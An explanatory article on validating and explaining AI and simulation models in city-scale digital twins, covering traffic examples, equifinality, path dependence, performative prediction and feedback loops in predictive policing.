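# Validating and Explaining AI Models in City-Scale Digital Twins

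## What is a city-scale digital twin, and what does AI do in it?

A city-scale digital twin is a set of linked computer models of a city. The people who run it update the models with data from the city and use them to predict the effects of decisions, such as closing a street or enlarging a storm drain. Some of the models are conventional simulators, built from equations or rules that people wrote. Others are learned models, which get their behaviour from training on data. The two kinds fail in different ways, so it helps to know which one produced a given forecast.

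### Definition

The term "digital twin" came out of NASA around 2010 as a name for a simulation of a particular aircraft or spacecraft, kept up to date with sensor readings from the real vehicle. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) widened the term to cover any natural, engineered or social system, including cities. Under its definition, a digital twin imitates the structure and behaviour of the real system, is updated with data from that system as it changes, can make predictions, and informs decisions. Information must also flow both ways, so that data from the city update the model and the model's results lead to changes in the city.

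The flow from the model back to the city need not be automatic. A council can complete the loop slowly by reading a forecast, closing a street and feeding the new traffic counts back into the model. *The uptake of urban digital twins in the built environment* (Omrany, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers use the term "digital shadow" when data flow only from the city to the model.

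A 3D city map doesn't meet this definition because it makes no predictions. It may show the height of every building on a street, but not where cars would go if the street closed. An ordinary simulation does make predictions, but typically a consultant fits it to one year's survey and uses it for a single study. Weather forecasting is closer to a digital twin because forecasters have long corrected their models with new observations. However, several experts told the committee that the term has no agreed definition, and a city that announces a digital twin may have any of these things.

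### The component models

A subsystem is a part of the city that has its own model. Modellers include traffic most often. The classic travel model estimates how many trips each district produces, where they go, by what means and along which roads. Agent-based models simulate individuals instead. In MATSim, a widely used agent-based model, every simulated person has a daily plan that lists activities, times and means of travel (*Building the road network for city-scale active transport simulation models*, 2021). Land-use and housing models estimate, over periods of years, where households and firms will settle, what developers will build and how rents will change.

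Building-energy models calculate heating, cooling and electricity use from floor area, insulation, weather and occupancy, usually by sorting a city's buildings into a limited number of types. Flood models follow rain over the ground and through the drains to estimate where it floods and how deep the water gets. Air-quality models calculate how wind carries emissions around buildings. *A Digital Urban Twin Enabling Interactive Pollution Predictions and Enhanced Planning* (2025) describes a twin that takes readings from measuring stations and lets a planner add trees or buildings to see how the pollution changes.

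All of these began as conventional simulators. Linking them is less common than the definition suggests. *What Have Urban Digital Twins Contributed to Urban Planning and Decision Making?* (Azadi, Kasraian and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 papers that implement a city twin. Of these, 25 stayed within a single discipline, and only three joined more than two.

### Four jobs for AI

**Forecasting from sensor data.** A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers so that the network's outputs match known examples. A graph neural network uses data arranged on a graph, a set of points joined by lines. For traffic, the points can be junctions and the lines roads. Each layer of the network updates the numbers stored at a junction by combining them with those at nearby junctions, so information from a traffic counter spreads along the roads.

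*Reconstructing hourly traffic on every street of a capital* (Jurado, Wemmert and Reiminger, 2026) describes a graph network for Paris, where counters cover 1,573 of 32,163 road segments. Its two layers let each junction draw on counters up to six junctions away. The model starts with the median count for that class of road at that hour, then corrects it using live readings. To train it, the researchers hid some counters and adjusted the network to reproduce the hidden values. The model estimates traffic for the current hour on roads without counters, whereas most graph networks for traffic forecast the next readings at places that already have sensors.

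A surrogate model is a fast learned model trained to imitate a slower simulator. *Metalearning traffic assignment for network disruptions with graph convolutional neural networks* (2026) trained a graph neural network on 24,864 runs of a conventional traffic model of Eastern Massachusetts, covering 336 sets of road closures with 74 patterns of trips each. The road network had 258 links, far fewer than that of Paris. Because the training targets were simulated flows, even a perfect imitation would reproduce any errors the simulator makes about real drivers.

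**Synthetic populations.** Agent-based models need a population, but modellers rarely have complete records of the real one. Instead, they generate a synthetic population, a list of invented households whose ages, incomes and car ownership match the census totals for each district. Some researchers now also use a language model to make the simulated residents' daily choices, as in *GATSim* (2025).

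**Choosing actions.** Some models output a decision, such as the timing of traffic lights. In reinforcement learning, a training program tries many timings in a simulator, scores each by a measure such as total waiting time, and shifts towards those that scored well. In *The role of computational science in digital twins*, Willcox (who chaired the National Academies committee) and Segundo see promise in this approach for twins that must adapt, but also a gap between the theoretical guarantees and the methods that work in practice.

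### What if this street closes?

A typical question for a city's digital twin is where traffic will go if the city closes a bridge in one direction or both. Gert Vervaet, who worked on a twin of Ghent in the EU-funded project DUET, gave this example in the European Commission's *On a mission to transform our cities*. DUET's team answered such questions by connecting a traffic model for Flanders to models of air quality and noise.

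To forecast the effect of removing a bridge, a planner copies a model of the current city, deletes the bridge from the copy, and compares the results of the two versions. *Evaluating Impacts of Traffic Regulations in Complex Mobility Systems Using Scenario-Based Simulations* (Burzacchi and Pistore, 2026) applies a similar method to a proposed traffic restriction in Bologna, with the two versions labelled "as-is" and "what-if". Both versions need a table of how many vehicle trips people want to make between each pair of districts, which modellers estimate from surveys, traffic counts or phone data.

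Next, the traffic model assigns those vehicles to roads. In a made-up example, 800 vehicles an hour head for the centre in the morning peak, by any of three routes. The bridge takes 6 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 200 vehicles an hour that use it. The ring road takes 8 minutes when empty and slows at the same rate. A residential street takes 10 minutes when empty and, being narrow, gets a minute slower for every 50 vehicles an hour. The usual assumption is that drivers switch routes until nobody can save time by switching again, so all the routes in use take equally long. Today, 600 vehicles therefore take the bridge and 200 the ring road, at 9 minutes each, and none take the residential street. Without the bridge, 720 take the ring road and 80 the residential street, and the trip lasts 11.6 minutes.

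This assumes that the same 800 people still drive. If a tenth of them cycle or stay at home instead, the ring road gets 656 vehicles and the residential street 64. That guess about people's habits lowers the predicted traffic on the residential street by a fifth. Burzacchi and Pistore openly treat behavioural responses as assumptions in their own model. They compare the results of each assumption but don't try to find out which is true.

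The traffic flows then go to the other models. A Flemish government project described by VLAIO, the region's innovation agency, passes vehicle-kilometres from one model to the next. An emissions model multiplies the distance driven by what the local fleet emits per kilometre, and an air-quality model estimates how those emissions spread through the streets. Over years, shops and rents near the bridge may also change, which would change the trips people make. If the council does close the bridge, the modellers can use new traffic counts to correct the model.

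AI could be used at several points in this chain. A network like the Paris one could estimate current flows on streets without counters, but it could not forecast traffic without the bridge, because it needs live counter readings and none exist yet for that situation. A surrogate could replace the traffic model so that planners get an answer during a meeting. Simulated residents might replace the guess that a tenth would stop driving, and reinforcement learning might be used to retime the lights on the ring road.

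### Checking and explaining

The National Academies committee took its terms for checking models from an older report on the reliability of complex models. The bridge example illustrates these terms.

Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. Traffic programs adjust their answer repeatedly, and one that stops too early might return 760 and 40 when the equations give 720 and 80.

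Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches observations. Here, this means tuning the travel times and penalties until the model reproduces today's counts of 600 and 200. But these counts give almost no information about the residential street, because nobody uses it as a short cut today. An empty-road travel time of 15 minutes on that street would fit the counts as well as 10 minutes, but the model would then predict that the street stays empty after the closure. Jurado and colleagues point out that fitting conventional traffic models to counts constrains the flows at the counters but does not guarantee accurate flows on other roads.

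Validation means determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended use. For example, if a model predicts that about 80 vehicles an hour will turn up once the bridge has closed, validation means checking whether they do.

Uncertainty quantification estimates how far the output may be from the truth and which sources contribute to that uncertainty. If the share of people who stop driving is between 0 and 10%, the forecast for the residential street ranges from 64 to 80. If the empty-road travel time is between 10 and 15 minutes, the forecast ranges from 0 to 80, so it makes sense to measure that travel time next.

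A model is validated "for its intended use", so calling it "validated" without naming the use is incomplete. At hidden counters in districts that have other counters, the Paris model is off by about a quarter of the average flow. On the few local streets with counters, the relative error is about half. Those errors might be acceptable for estimating emissions on the main roads, but not for predicting whether a back street will get 80 more cars an hour. The Paris researchers also never tested their model on closures. Validation results also go out of date, because the city, its sensors and the model all change. The committee therefore expects validation to be a continuing task, although Willcox and Segundo say that continual checking of twins that update in real time is not yet computationally feasible.

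Explaining a model is separate from checking it. An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow directly. The bridge example qualifies, since anyone can work out by hand how to get from 800 vehicles to 720 and 80. Nobody can do that with the Paris network's 367,459 adjustable numbers, so it needs an explanation method, a procedure applied after training to estimate which inputs the output depended on. A common method computes Shapley values, which measure an input's average contribution to a prediction over all the orders in which inputs can be added. The results describe the model and may not describe the city. For instance, weather inputs had no significant effect in the Paris model, more likely because the live counter readings already reflect the effects of rain than because Parisians drive the same in the rain. Conventional simulators can also be hard to interpret,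 since a million agents following simple rules can produce a traffic jam that is very hard to trace.

### What existing twins do

Of the 40 implementations that Azadi and colleagues reviewed, 28 include simulation or prediction. None had been used or tested in official planning or decision-making. Most were small laboratory trials, and the few open to the public were typically data platforms with a basic 3D view. Because the review covers prototypes described in research papers, the share of twins in city offices that predict anything is probably lower than 28 in 40.

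Hiller, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Urban Digital Twins Across Regions*, graded the data links of 99 twins, most of them European. Fifteen reported a two-way link with the city, 39 took in real-time data and 33 used only static data. The other 12 were just maps, 3D models or scans, although the researchers had tried to exclude pure displays. None of the 99 ran autonomously, and 56 were not yet in regular operation. The sample is not representative, and the grades rest mostly on published descriptions because few of the twins are open to inspection. The scale has no grade for prediction, so a twin that takes in real-time data may only display it. There seems to be no good count of operating city twins that forecast.

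Dubai's and Bologna's digital twins differ in how much they emphasise simulation. Dubai launched its twin in July 2026 with 3D models of more than 195,000 buildings and 1,500 layers of map data, according to *Dubai creates digital twin of itself* (Quirke, 2026). The stated applications include rainfall simulation, but most of the description concerns inventory. Simulation is more central in Bologna. Cities Today's *How Bologna is using its data valley to rethink city governance* reports that the twin's most advanced use is testing changes to traffic rules and vehicle access, and the city planned to launch it in December 2026. The restriction that Burzacchi and Pistore simulated there is hypothetical, so there are no counts yet to compare with their forecast.

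## Why can a city model not be validated like a model of a machine?

Engineers who model a pump can put it on a test bench, set its speed and inflow, and compare the measured pressure with the model's prediction. If the two differ, they can change one setting at a time to find out why. If they wreck the pump, they can replace it with another from the same production line. Even then, validation is difficult. Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that engineers can verify a program with a high degree of confidence, but that validating the mathematical model behind it remains the main bottleneck, partly because the input data are uncertain. People who model cities have the same problem, but they cannot put a city on a test bench or replace it if a test damages it.

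### One city, one history

A council that closes a bridge can count the traffic afterwards, but it has to estimate what the traffic would have been in the same months with the bridge open. Suppose traffic in the centre falls by 5% in a spring when the price of petrol also rises. The counts alone don't show how much of the fall came from the closure, and the council can't repeat that spring with petrol at the old price. Another city might serve as the comparison, but only if the two would have changed in the same way without the closure, which is itself an assumption about how cities work.

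A city model is easier to validate for events that recur. A city has about 250 working-day rush hours a year, so modellers can test a method of forecasting tomorrow's rush hour many times under similar conditions. They can observe the opening of a new metro line only once, and its effects on where people live may take twenty years to show.

### An open system

A well-known argument that such models can't be validated at all comes from the earth sciences. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, discuss conventional simulators of groundwater and rock chemistry, including those that US agencies used to assess a proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada. They argue that no one can prove a model true unless the system is closed, which means roughly that the model takes account of everything that can affect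 the result, and that only logic and mathematics have closed systems.

A city is an open system, so events outside a model can make its forecast fail. A modeller may predict that closing a bridge will move traffic to the ring road, and may be right about how drivers choose routes. The forecast can still fail if a water main bursts under the ring road that week. The system is also open because the model's inputs are not fully known. A groundwater model needs a figure for how easily water passes through every block of rock, but hydrologists have measurements from only some places. A traffic model's table of trips between districts is already the output of another model, with its own assumptions.

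These extra assumptions make test results hard to interpret. If the forecast and the counts disagree, the error may be in the theory of route choice or in the trip table. If they agree, two errors may have cancelled. A model with a tenth too many trips can match the bridge counts exactly if it also sends too small a share of them over the bridge. It is therefore a fallacy to conclude that a model is correct because it matches the counts. Oreskes and colleagues accept that a match gives a model some support, and more when the observations are many and varied. They call this confirmation and hold that it is always partial.

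They also cite a review of five studies in which hydrologists checked the forecasts of groundwater models against what later happened. None of the five models had predicted accurately. Such forecasts typically fail because the modellers misconceived the system or didn't foresee a change in it, and several of the five models relied on records too short to cover the range of natural conditions. Five models is a small sample, but groundwater follows known physical laws and doesn't respond to prices or news, so there is little reason to expect better from a model of where people will live.

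The logical part of the argument applies to every claim about the natural world, as Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge, so it shows less about cities than it seems to. A pump could also fail for a reason that its model leaves out. But engineers can come close to closing the system by controlling what reaches the test bench, and no council can do that with a city. Openness is therefore a matter of degree. It is a reason to trust a good fit less, but the fit is still some evidence for the model.

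### Behaviour that changes

People in a city change their habits for many reasons, whereas a pump wears out at a rate that engineers can measure on other pumps. Modellers call a process non-stationary if its structure or parameters vary over time or from place to place. The land-use modeller Dan Brown gives the collapse of a housing market as an example in *The Challenges of Non-Stationarity, Multi- and Equi-Finality in Validating Land Change Models*. A model may have predicted well before the collapse, but that is little evidence of how well it will predict afterwards.

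Every forecast assumes that something stays constant. The strictest assumption is business as usual. In a scenario, the modeller changes some conditions and holds the rest fixed. Simulating people who learn and adapt allows a weaker assumption, but someone has to write the rules for how they learn, and those rules usually stay fixed. People also react to forecasts and policies, which creates feedback loops, where a change alters its own cause.

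Changes in people's behaviour also limit how useful historical data is. One year of counts may vary too little to determine a model's parameters, while thirty years of counts partly reflect behaviour that has since changed.

### Early accidents

A process is path-dependent if early events, including accidental ones, influence what happens later. A shop opens in a field, a few households settle near it, another shop opens to serve them, and twenty years later there is a suburb that could have grown somewhere else.

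In *Path dependence and the validation of agent-based spatial models of land use* (2005), Brown, Page and colleagues measured how much chance and path dependence can distort a validation test. They ran a conventional agent-based simulator on an artificial landscape of 101 by 101 cells. Each new resident looks at a random sample of cells, 15 in most of the experiments, and settles in the best one, judged by scenery, distance to services and number of neighbours. Service centres open near recent arrivals. The researchers took the map from one run as the truth. Then they ran the same model at least 30 times with different random choices and counted how many of the built-up cells each run placed correctly. Since the same model had produced the "true" map, every error came from chance and path dependence.

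On average, the runs placed between 22% and 82% of the development correctly, depending on the settings. The 22% came from a landscape with two scenic areas in opposite corners, where growth went to one or the other depending on where the first residents settled. A planning office that saw that score would probably reject the model, even though it was perfect.

Another of their experiments is more worrying, because a wrong model scored higher than the correct one. The landscape again had two scenic areas, and the researchers chose as the truth a run in which the north-western one had filled up. The model that produced this run scored only 35% on average, because many of its runs filled up the other area. The researchers then gave the simulated residents a preference for the western edge of the map, as if there were a lakeshore there. The true process had no such preference, but the altered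 model scored 64%. Anyone who chose between the two models by their fit might have concluded that growth was bound to go west, although in the true process an early service centre in the south-east could have drawn it there.

### Two models, the same counts

Equifinality is the situation in which different models or parameter values fit the same observations equally well. It can arise with no chance or path dependence at all, as a constructed example shows. Suppose that the number of cars crossing a bridge each day is

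cars = 13,000 − b × (toll + v × hours)

Here "hours" is the length of the trip, v is the dollar value drivers put on an hour of their time, and b is the number of cars that disappear for each extra dollar of cost. The trip takes 30 minutes and there is no toll. In model A, b is 500 and v is $12, so the half hour costs a driver the equivalent of $6. That removes 3,000 cars and leaves 10,000. In model B, b is 250 and v is $24, so the half hour costs the equivalent of $12 and also leaves 10,000 cars.

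Without a toll, only the product of b and v matters. It is 6,000 in both models, so both formulas reduce to 13,000 − 6,000 × hours and give the same result for every travel time. The council then proposes a $9 toll.

| Situation | Cars in model A | Cars in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes, no toll | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| 30 minutes, no toll | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 40 minutes, no toll | 9,000 | 9,000 |
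| 30 minutes, $9 toll | 5,500 | 7,750 |

Ignoring the time that the remaining drivers save as traffic thins, the toll removes 4,500 cars in A and 2,250 in B. The council would collect $49,500 a day if A is right and $69,750 if B is. To cut traffic to 7,000 cars, it would need a toll of $6 under A and $12 under B. There are many other candidates, since any b and v that multiply to 6,000 fit the counts equally well.

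More data of the same kind won't help, even though a steady supply of data is a digital twin's main advantage over an ordinary simulation. Marçal Russo, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Do urban digital twins need agents?*, suggest that modellers could stop a twin from drifting away from the city by using data assimilation, which weather forecasters use to combine a model with new observations. This would keep the twin close to today's traffic, but as long as there is no toll, every new count fits A and B equally well. A neural network trained on the same counts would have the same problem, because training can't reveal the effect of an input that is always zero.

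A change in price would distinguish the two models. A trial toll of $1 would remove 500 cars in model A and 250 in model B, and a few weeks of traffic counts might reveal the difference. Raising parking charges might work too, if drivers treat a dollar of parking like a dollar of toll. Modellers can also take a value of time from a survey, or from a city that already has a toll if they assume its drivers are similar.

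### Moroni and Lee

The planning scholar Stefano Moroni (2025) argues in *Insurmountable limitations of city-scale digital twins* that some limits on city models will remain whatever data people collect. He distinguishes between simple, complicated and complex systems. A garage is simple, with few parts and one purpose. An airport or a sewer network is complicated because it has many parts, but it still has one purpose and usually one owner. A city is complex because it has many owners, no common purpose, and parts that keep affecting one another.

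Moroni uses the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between specific predictions, which describe particular events with some precision, and pattern predictions, which describe only the kind of event to expect. For instance, economists can predict that prices will fall with distance from the most accessible place in a city, but not exactly how steeply, because that depends partly on uses for land and buildings that nobody has discovered yet. In Moroni's view, digital twins can make specific predictions about simple and complicated systems, but only pattern predictions about a whole city.

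Moroni's main reason is what he calls dispersed knowledge, the practical knowledge people have of their own time and place. It is often tacit, it changes from day to day, and each person holds a different piece of it. A shopkeeper may know which customers would follow the shop to another street without being able to explain how. He argues that nobody could gather this knowledge into one database, however many sensors a city installed, because it doesn't exist as a whole anywhere.

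The article is theoretical and doesn't test any forecasts. Its premise about knowledge seems right, but the premise alone doesn't establish the conclusion, because forecasting a total may not require the knowledge behind each decision. In the toll example, modellers need only b and v, and they could estimate both from what drivers do without learning anyone's reasons. Dispersed knowledge is a bigger obstacle when people can respond in ways nobody has thought of, as when owners find new uses for land over twenty years.

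Moroni also accepts that roads, water pipes and sewers allow specific predictions, since their goals are well defined and behaviour doesn't change much. That seems reasonable for sewers, but for roads it depends on the question. Retiming the traffic lights next Tuesday probably meets those conditions, but introducing a $9 toll doesn't. It may therefore be more useful to classify questions, rather than systems, by how much their answers depend on people changing what they do.

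In *The role of complexity for digital twins of cities* (2023), Caldarelli, Arcaute and colleagues say they think cities resemble living systems more than machines, and they list overfitting and lack of validation among the challenges for digital twins. But they expect twins to supply data that researchers can use to calibrate and validate models of how people interact.

In *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973), Douglass Lee made a more practical criticism of the large conventional models that planners had tried to use. He concluded that they had generally achieved none of their goals and that there was little reason to expect better. He attributed this partly to their heavy data requirements and to complexity that their intended users couldn't understand. He also argued that for each purpose there was either a cheaper way to achieve it or a better purpose to pursue.

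Part of Lee's critique is out of date. Computers are far faster, cities have much more data, and planning agencies in various countries now use linked land-use and transport models. This shows that such models are practical, but not that they are accurate. Lee's complaint about complexity is probably stronger now, because a neural network is harder for a planner to follow than any model he was criticising. In *Forty years after Lee's Requiem*, te Brömmelstroet, Pelzer and Geertman (2014) were still asking whether the field had got beyond his "seven sins".

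### Good enough for what?

A common reply to this is that a model need only be fit for its purpose. The dispute over validation also arises in ecology. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) found that some authors called validation essential, some called it impossible, and others thought a test can only show that a model is invalid.

The toll example supports the reply up to a point. Suppose that roadworks will add ten minutes to the trip. Models A and B both predict a loss of 1,000 cars, and counts from days with different travel times can confirm that figure, so it doesn't matter which model is true. But those counts give no reason to prefer either model for predicting the effect of the toll. A useful test therefore has to include changes in whatever the decision will change, in this case the toll.

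Oreskes and colleagues object that someone has to decide what counts as adequate. They quote a hydrologist who proposed that modellers switch to a more plausible but still acceptable standard when uncertain data put the original out of reach, and they ask who would judge that. This worry is fair, but it mostly applies to standards that people adjust after seeing how the model does. If a council decides in advance that the toll forecast must be right to within 1,000 cars a day, it can see before any toll begins that the evidence falls short, because A and B differ by 2,250.

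Nobody can set one such standard for a whole city, though, because a city has no single purpose. This is one reason to accept Marçal Russo and colleagues' advice to give up the idea of one detailed mirror of the city and state what each model is for. They interviewed staff responsible for digital twins in four Dutch municipalities. Three of the municipalities were building twins to answer particular questions, such as where to put new houses while adding eight square metres of greenery for each one. The fourth was building a general data platform for the whole city. It is fairly clear what would count as a wrong answer from the housing twin, but much less clear for the platform.

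The same researchers prefer agent-based models with causal rules to models that only reproduce correlations, since causal rules should carry over better to new policies. That is sound if the rules are the right ones. But A, B and the model with the imaginary lakeshore all contain causal rules, so having such rules does not guarantee that they are right.

Another reply is to test a model only on what it can reasonably predict. A land-use model may be unable to predict where each house will go but still get the typical size of built-up clusters, or the distance between them, right. Brown and colleagues calculated four such measures. In the artificial landscapes, the runs nearly always matched the "true" map on these measures, even when they put development in the wrong places. That may be enough for someone who wants to know how far sprawl will break up the countryside.

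A model can fail these tests, but passing them proves little. The lakeshore model matched the patterns about as well as the true model did. When the researchers applied their simulator to Washtenaw County, Michigan, it also did well on most of the measures. But they had chosen its parameters partly by trying about a dozen combinations and looking for the best visual match to the 1995 map, the same map they then tested it against. Much of the pattern was also already present in the starting maps.

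Brown and colleagues also devised a sharper test that allows for path dependence. They ran the model many times and treated the cells that were developed in more than 90% of the runs as firm predictions. If path dependence were the only source of error, most of these predictions should be correct. In the artificial landscapes, when the true model made any firm predictions of development, between 74% and 99% of them were correct. In Washtenaw County, the figures were 9% and 16% for the two earliest starting maps, which the researchers had made by shrinking the built-up areas of 1978. Path dependence can hardly explain errors that large. The researchers concluded that some features of the model were missing or wrong, and suggested that the cause might be its map of scenic quality or its omission of soil.

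The false lakeshore model would have passed this test too, with 94% of its firm predictions correct. One way to find the error would be to ask residents. *Participatory evaluation of agent-based land-use models* (Millington, Demeritt and Romero-Calcerrada, 2011) suggests that evaluation by local stakeholders may be preferable for models of this kind, because it is hard to draw boundaries around an open system. Residents would know whether anyone had moved west for the lake, though they are less likely to know how many cars a $9 toll would remove.

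## How do feedback loops make a good forecast go wrong?

The simulated settlers in Brown and colleagues' landscapes never saw a forecast of where they would settle, but real residents and the officials who build their roads do see forecasts and can respond to them. A model that leaves out this feedback can be wrong even if its equations and data are right.

Some feedback loops would exist in the city even without a model. For example, a new road changes how people travel, which changes where they live, which fills the road. Other loops arise when drivers or officials act on the twin's forecasts. If operators retrain a learned model on observations shaped by its earlier advice, they add a loop through its training data. Loops can also form between the twin's component models, depending on how the models are joined.

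### New roads fill up

If a region adds 10% to its motorway lanes, a traffic model with a fixed table of trips will predict faster journeys, because the same cars have more room. But faster journeys encourage people to drive more and attract trucks and new residents, so the new lanes change the trips that the model held fixed.

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, estimated how much of the new road space fills with traffic. They used observed rather than simulated traffic, for 228 US metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Their main difficulty was that governments don't build roads at random. A simple comparison exaggerates the effect of roads if governments build where they expect growth, and understates it if they build to prop up declining cities.

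The researchers therefore looked for differences in road supply that had nothing to do with recent demand, and found them in a 1947 plan for the interstate highways, a map of the railways in 1898 and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. These routes help to predict where the highways are today, but they predate recent demand. The preferred estimate is that 10% more lane-kilometres of interstate highway cause 10.3% more driving on them, with a margin of error from about 8% to 12.5%. Each lane ends up about as full as before, and the predicted gain in speed disappears. Because the surveys were ten years apart, they can't show how quickly this happens.

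Duranton and Turner also estimated where the extra traffic comes from. Trucks account for 19–29% of it, more driving by residents for 9–39%, people moving to the area for 5–21%, and drivers diverted from other roads for 0–10%. A model that only lets drivers change their route, like the one in the bridge example, would therefore capture at most a tenth of the new traffic.

The result is strongest for interstate highways. For other major urban roads the estimates are lower, between 6.7% and 8.9%, and come from simple comparisons because the old maps don't predict where those roads are. Road building also doesn't explain most of the growth in traffic, since interstate lanes in the average metropolitan area grew by 12% over the twenty years while driving on them doubled.

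### Acting on the forecast

The loop through the twin can be much faster. In a made-up example, 2,000 cars drive to the centre each morning by one of two routes, and each route takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. The twin forecasts 1,200 cars on route A and 800 on route B, so A will take 22 minutes and B will take 18. The city's app therefore advises drivers to take B.

| Drivers who switch from A to B | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Average for all drivers |
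|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 18 | 20.4 |
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 400 | 18 | 22 | 20.4 |
| 600 | 16 | 24 | 21.6 |

The forecast is right if nobody acts on it. If 200 drivers switch, it is wrong by two minutes on each route, but the advice still helps. If 600 switch, it is wrong by six minutes, and the people who followed the advice spend 24 minutes on a trip that would have taken them 22. Once more than 400 drivers switch, a third of those on A, the average trip takes longer than it would have without the app.

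*Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) describes how navigation apps repeatedly sent drivers off congested highways and through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, in 2017. Those streets then became congested too.

### Forecasts that remain true when people use them

A natural response is to retrain the model on what happened and try again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this succeeds in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, and they give traffic forecasts as an example. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that economists had related ideas about published forecasts as early as the 1920s. Perdomo and colleagues added a theory for learned models.

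In their notation, θ stands for the model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data that the world produces while people are using model θ. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a data point Z. Retraining replaces the current parameters θₜ with the ones that have the smallest average loss on the data that θₜ produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

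A fixed point is a θ that this step leaves unchanged. Such a model is the best fit to the data that its own use generates, so there is no reason to retrain it. Perdomo and colleagues call it performatively stable. They proved that retraining converges to a single stable point, whatever the starting model, if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit change in θ, so it measures how strongly the world responds to the model. The size of a shift is the least work it would take to reshape the old data distribution into the new one if both were piles of earth. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, so a larger γ means that the data determine the parameters more precisely. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. A shift in the data moves the best-fitting parameters by at most β/γ times its size,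 and the new parameters then shift the data by at most ε times that movement. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of changes is smaller than the one before.

Suppose that every morning, out of habit, 1,200 drivers set out to take route A and 800 to take route B. For each minute by which the app says one route is faster, k drivers switch to it, and each switch narrows the gap between the routes by a fiftieth of a minute. If the app announces that B is g minutes faster, the actual gap is therefore 4 − (k/50) × g minutes, where 4 is the gap when nobody switches. Every night the operators retrain the model to forecast the gap they have just observed.

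If k is 25, the announced gap goes 4, 2, 3, 2.5, 2.75 and settles at about 2.67 minutes, and the forecast is correct every day from then on. If k is 50, the announced gap alternates between 4 and 0 and is wrong every day. If k is 150, the swings grow until all the drivers take one route one morning and the other route the next. For squared error, γ equals β, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1. Here ε is k/50, so retraining settles only if fewer than 50 drivers respond to each minute of the announced gap.

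Perdomo and colleagues also show that the condition can't simply be relaxed, because retraining never settles in some cases with larger ε. In a city version of their simplest example, officials open an extra lane whenever the forecast chance of a jam is at least one half, and the lane always prevents the jam. A forecast of 1 leads to no jam, so the retrained model forecasts 0, the lane stays shut and the jam returns. No forecast is stable in this example. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such sudden jumps are common wherever decision-makers act once a prediction crosses a threshold.

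The theorem is less reassuring for a real twin. Its assumption about the curvature of the loss generally fails for neural networks. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but drivers may learn to distrust an app that has misled them. In practice, the theorem mainly shows that operators need to know how strongly people respond to forecasts.

A stable forecast is also not necessarily the most useful one. With k at 25, announcing the stable gap of 2.67 minutes moves about 67 drivers, but 200 have to move to balance the two routes. To move that many, the app would have to announce a gap of 8 minutes, and the true gap would then be zero. The operators have to decide whether the app should give drivers an accurate forecast or balance the routes, since here it can't do both.

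### Models that collect their own evidence

Route advice tends to close the gap that prompted it, but other feedback loops reinforce themselves. For example, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other US cities used to decide where to patrol. PredPol assumes that a crime makes others nearby more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks, and it estimates the strength of this effect from records of past incidents. Officers record more crime where they patrol, so the program's predictions affect the data it learns from next.

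The researchers first represented this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts. Each day they draw a ball, send the only officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. They generously assumed that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Even so, if crime turns up on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the officer ends up always going to the second. A fair split of visits would be about 48 to 52. If the two rates are equal, the final split depends on chance and on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start.

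The researchers then used data from Oakland, California, where the police had recorded 609 incidents in one area and 379 in another. Estimates of drug use suggested that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols, but in the urn simulation it ended up with all of them. When the researchers ran PredPol's prediction method through 300 simulated years, its allocations varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right share. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the problem but did not remove it.

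These were simulations based on real records, so they show what the loop can do but don't measure its effect on patrols in any city. The mechanism isn't specific to crime. A learned model that sends inspectors to the drains it expects to be blocked will mostly receive reports of blockages in those drains.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding the incidents that officers discover in a district in proportion to how often police are sent there. If police go to a district 90% of the time, the operators discard 90% of the incidents discovered there, and if police go 10% of the time, they discard 10%. In the simulations, this brought the allocations back to about the right shares without changing PredPol itself. However, the method assumes that officers find crime at its true rate, and the researchers cite considerable evidence that crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime. It also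 requires some visits to both districts, because it cannot recover data that was never collected.

### Tests after the forecast is in use

Engineers usually test a learned model on stored data held out from training. That measures how well it would have predicted a city that wasn't using it. In the route example, the forecast of 22 and 18 minutes would score perfectly on past mornings but could still be off by six minutes on the first day the app goes live.

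After launch, the records can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a twin warns of a jam on 50 mornings, and a jam would have formed on 40 of them without intervention. Officials retime the traffic lights and prevent 30 of those jams. The records then show 10 jams after 50 warnings, so a model that was right four times out of five appears to be right one time in five. If its operators retrain it on those records, it will learn to treat the conditions that lead to jams as mostly harmless. The warnings will then stop, so officials will no longer retime the lights and the jams will return.

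A self-fulfilling forecast, by contrast, looks better than it is. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges more interest to a borrower it judges risky, which makes default more likely. The bank's records will then seem to confirm its judgement.

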